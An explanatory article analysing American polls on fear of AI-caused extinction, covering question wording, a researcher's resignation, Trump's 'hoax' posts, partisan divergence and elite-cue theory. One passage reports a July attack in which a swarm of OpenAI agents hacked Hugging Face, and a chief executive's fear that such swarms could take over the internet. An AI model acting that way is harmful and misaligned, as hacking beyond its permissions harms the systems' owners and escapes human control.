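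### Why the headline figures differ

Depending on the poll, the share of Americans who fear extinction by AI is about a quarter, about half or nearly three-quarters. The lowest figure comes from a survey by the magazine The Argument, in which 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The highest is Quinnipiac's. YouGov's figures fall in between, including one from late 2024 that appears in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

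| Poll | People asked | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarketingProfs (YouGov), 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Jain, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | AI likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
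| The Express Tribune (Public First), 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the difference comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", while YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would bring about "the end of the human race". AI could threaten human survival without ending the human race. People can also be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, and someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of it has good reason to be concerned.

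Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In YouGov's spring poll 18 per cent said they were not sure, while Quinnipiac's figures leave only 2 per cent without an opinion. Among YouGov respondents who gave an opinion, 54 per cent were concerned, which closes about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity and 20 per cent called the risk significant. The headline figure of 63 per cent also included the 26 per cent who chose "moderate", and would have been 37 per cent without them.

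Quinnipiac and Public First also ran their polls after a summer of bad news about AI. The best evidence of a trend comes from YouGov, which asked the same question in 2024 and 2026 and found a rise from 36 to 45 per cent. That is larger than sampling error would usually produce.

None of these answers is a considered estimate. In 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44 per cent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70 per cent said the same of nuclear weapons, 62 per cent of an act of God and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public will say that about aliens, answering "somewhat likely" does not show a strong belief. In August, YouGov (2025) instead asked 1,128 people to choose up to three of the most likely causes. Nuclear war led with 55 per cent, followed by climate change with 34 and a pandemic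 with 26.

### From a resignation to a "hoax"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said private companies should not make such decisions alone.

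The post drew more than 100 million views within days. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described "shock waves" that went far beyond the AI industry.

One reason was that a senior colleague agreed with him in public. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Companies can usually dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but that was much harder when the person in charge of the work said the same thing and stayed at the company.

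On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him that weekend.

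Donald Trump replied on Monday 14 September with six posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). He described the fear as "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia or "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). The same day he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

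Trump's main argument was that a slowdown would give China the lead. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because if the rules would ruin Anthropic, Amodei's request for them looks more sincere. Trump also took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, thereby conceding that somebody may need to restrain an AI company.

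### When the gap opened

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026. The share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

YouGov published this article by 15 September, the day after Trump's posts. It must have done most or all of the interviews before the posts, so they did not cause the gap.

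From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the Pew Research Center found the parties almost level, at 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026)). In YouGov's poll from the spring of 2026, 52 per cent of Democrats, 48 per cent of Republicans and 38 per cent of independents were concerned about AI ending the human race. The sample included only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about ten points, and the four-point gap could easily be chance.

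The gap may therefore have widened mostly between April and early September. It is hard to be sure, because many Democrats call themselves moderates, and comparing liberals with conservatives tends to show a wider gap than comparing Democrats with Republicans.

Polls taken during and after the posts found larger differences between the parties. YouGov ran one with The Economist and described it in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for another (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

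| Interviews in 2026 | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March to 2 April (YouGov) | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 13 to 15 September (The Express Tribune) | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| 18 to 21 September (YouGov) | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
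| 24 to 28 September (Labow) | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Every row uses a different question, so the gap's growth from 4 points to more than 20 can't simply be credited to Trump. The 24-point gap counts only people who chose "very serious", and the question covers every risk from AI, including lost jobs. The 22-point gap is about the pace of AI development. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want the government to limit AI's environmental harm, which could make them dislike fast development even if they never think about extinction. To measure the effect of the posts, a pollster would have to ask the same question just before and just after them.

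The posts evidently did not reassure most Republicans, a majority of whom still said two weeks later that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten Americans, including similar shares of Republicans and Democrats, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Elite cues, and what happened with climate change

Political scientists call Trump's posts an elite cue, meaning a signal from a political leader about what supporters should think. John Zaller explained in 1992 that such a cue works when a person hears the message, recognises which side it comes from, and accepts or rejects it on that basis. The public tends to move towards a view that leaders of both parties share. If the leaders disagree, opinions diverge most among the people who follow politics most closely.

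Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this on Trump's supporters in 2017. Trump had at times taken both sides of the same issue, so they told some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans became more favourable to whichever policy they believed he supported.

Such cues can easily shape opinion on AI extinction because few people know enough to judge the risk themselves. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump recast a complicated debate in the "partisan grammar" of hoaxes and traitors. Trump's supporters already know what to think of the Russia investigation and climate change, so once he groups AI with those, they can reject the warning without considering it.

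A cue can also push a leader's opponents the other way, which might explain why liberals moved and conservatives did not. This effect could have begun before the posts of 14 September, since liberals who disliked Trump had already had plenty of time to learn his position. Basu notes that the administration had long opposed regulating AI and that Sacks was already blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

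Opinion on climate change divided in a similar way. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half the supporters of each party thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with only about four in ten Republicans. Most of that gap came from Democrats becoming more convinced, just as most of the gap on AI came from liberals becoming more worried.

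The climate cue came from Democratic politicians as well as from sceptics. Jon Krosnick and colleagues interviewed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned for action on climate change in the autumn of 1997. Overall opinion barely moved, but Democrats came closer to the president's view and Republicans moved away from it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later studied decades of climate news and found that it often carried messages from Democratic politicians, and that Republican scepticism grew partly in reaction to those messages.

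This should worry people who warn about AI. If Democrats become the best-known messengers of the warning, Republicans may turn against it regardless of what Trump posts. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence draws attention to the warning but also associates it with the left. Steve Bannon's signature on the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence counters that association, which is the best reason for halt advocates to tolerate the quarrels within a coalition of left and right.

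Trump's comparison with climate change fails as an argument against the AI warning, because the planet did warm. But that does not make the AI warning right, since the two warnings rest on different evidence. Climate scientists could point to a measured rise in temperature, while AI experts disagree about a machine that does not exist yet. The comparison is also limited because oil companies had an obvious interest in casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies are giving the warning themselves.

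### Other reasons for the split

Liberals may simply distrust the people in charge. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the government was "just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". This distrust need not be tribal, because anyone who thinks the danger depends on whether governments act, and expects this government not to, has a sound reason to worry more.

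Pew's figures partly support this explanation. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, but the gap had disappeared within six months of Trump's return. If worry depended only on who held the White House, conservatives should have become less worried after 2024, yet YouGov found them just as worried about extinction in 2026 as in 2023. Perhaps progress in AI alarmed them about as much as the change of president reassured them.

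Distrust of AI companies is even more widespread. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Distrust this common cannot by itself explain why liberals changed their views and conservatives did not, unless liberals came to distrust the companies more as their leaders courted Trump. Distrust can also lead people to doubt the extinction warning, because these leaders are among the people giving it. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant what they said, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

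Conservatives use AI more, but this does not seem to explain why they are calmer about it. In March 2026, 28 per cent of very conservative Americans said they used AI regularly, compared with 18 per cent of very liberal Americans, according to YouGov (2026). But in YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Frequent users in 2023 were early adopters, so the pattern may have changed.

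Some of the gap between the parties may have little to do with AI. In early 2026 YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans said they were. YouGov did not specify the technology, so some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

A person's politics are still a poor predictor of whether they worry about extinction, whatever caused the partisan split. On YouGov's latest figures, guessing that every liberal was worried and every conservative was not would be right less than 60 per cent of the time. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Its full statistical model explained only 8 per cent of the variation in that concern.

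### Worry that rarely decides a vote

The Argument asked the 3,008 voters in its poll whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct and which two issues mattered most to them. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two issues. Of all the voters polled, 25 per cent thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it.

Of all voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely, but only about 2 per cent both expected it and made AI a priority. That is roughly 7 per cent of the people who expected extinction, almost the same as the 6 per cent of all voters who made AI a priority. Believing that AI will probably end humanity apparently made people no more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

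This may be partly because people do not fully believe what they tell pollsters, but some may also feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to driverless trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A voter who sees no way to affect a danger has little reason to choose a candidate because of it. Similarly, research has found that frightening messages work better when people believe the recommended action will help.

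Jobs are also a more familiar worry. Young adults were growing warier of AI well before Coxon resigned, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) connects this with fear of losing work. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than people over 60. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. So Americans who say AI threatens human survival may be picturing its use by a terrorist or a hostile government rather than a machine that escapes control.

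The Argument ran its survey three months before September's news, which may have made AI a higher priority for voters. By October, data centres had become a prominent issue in several midterm races, although people can oppose a data centre for its noise or electricity use. The September polls took place during a major news story, so they cannot show how long the extra worry lasted.

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI by then. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better. Politicians therefore still have room to choose a side, and many Republican voters would agree with a Republican who wants strict rules for AI companies.
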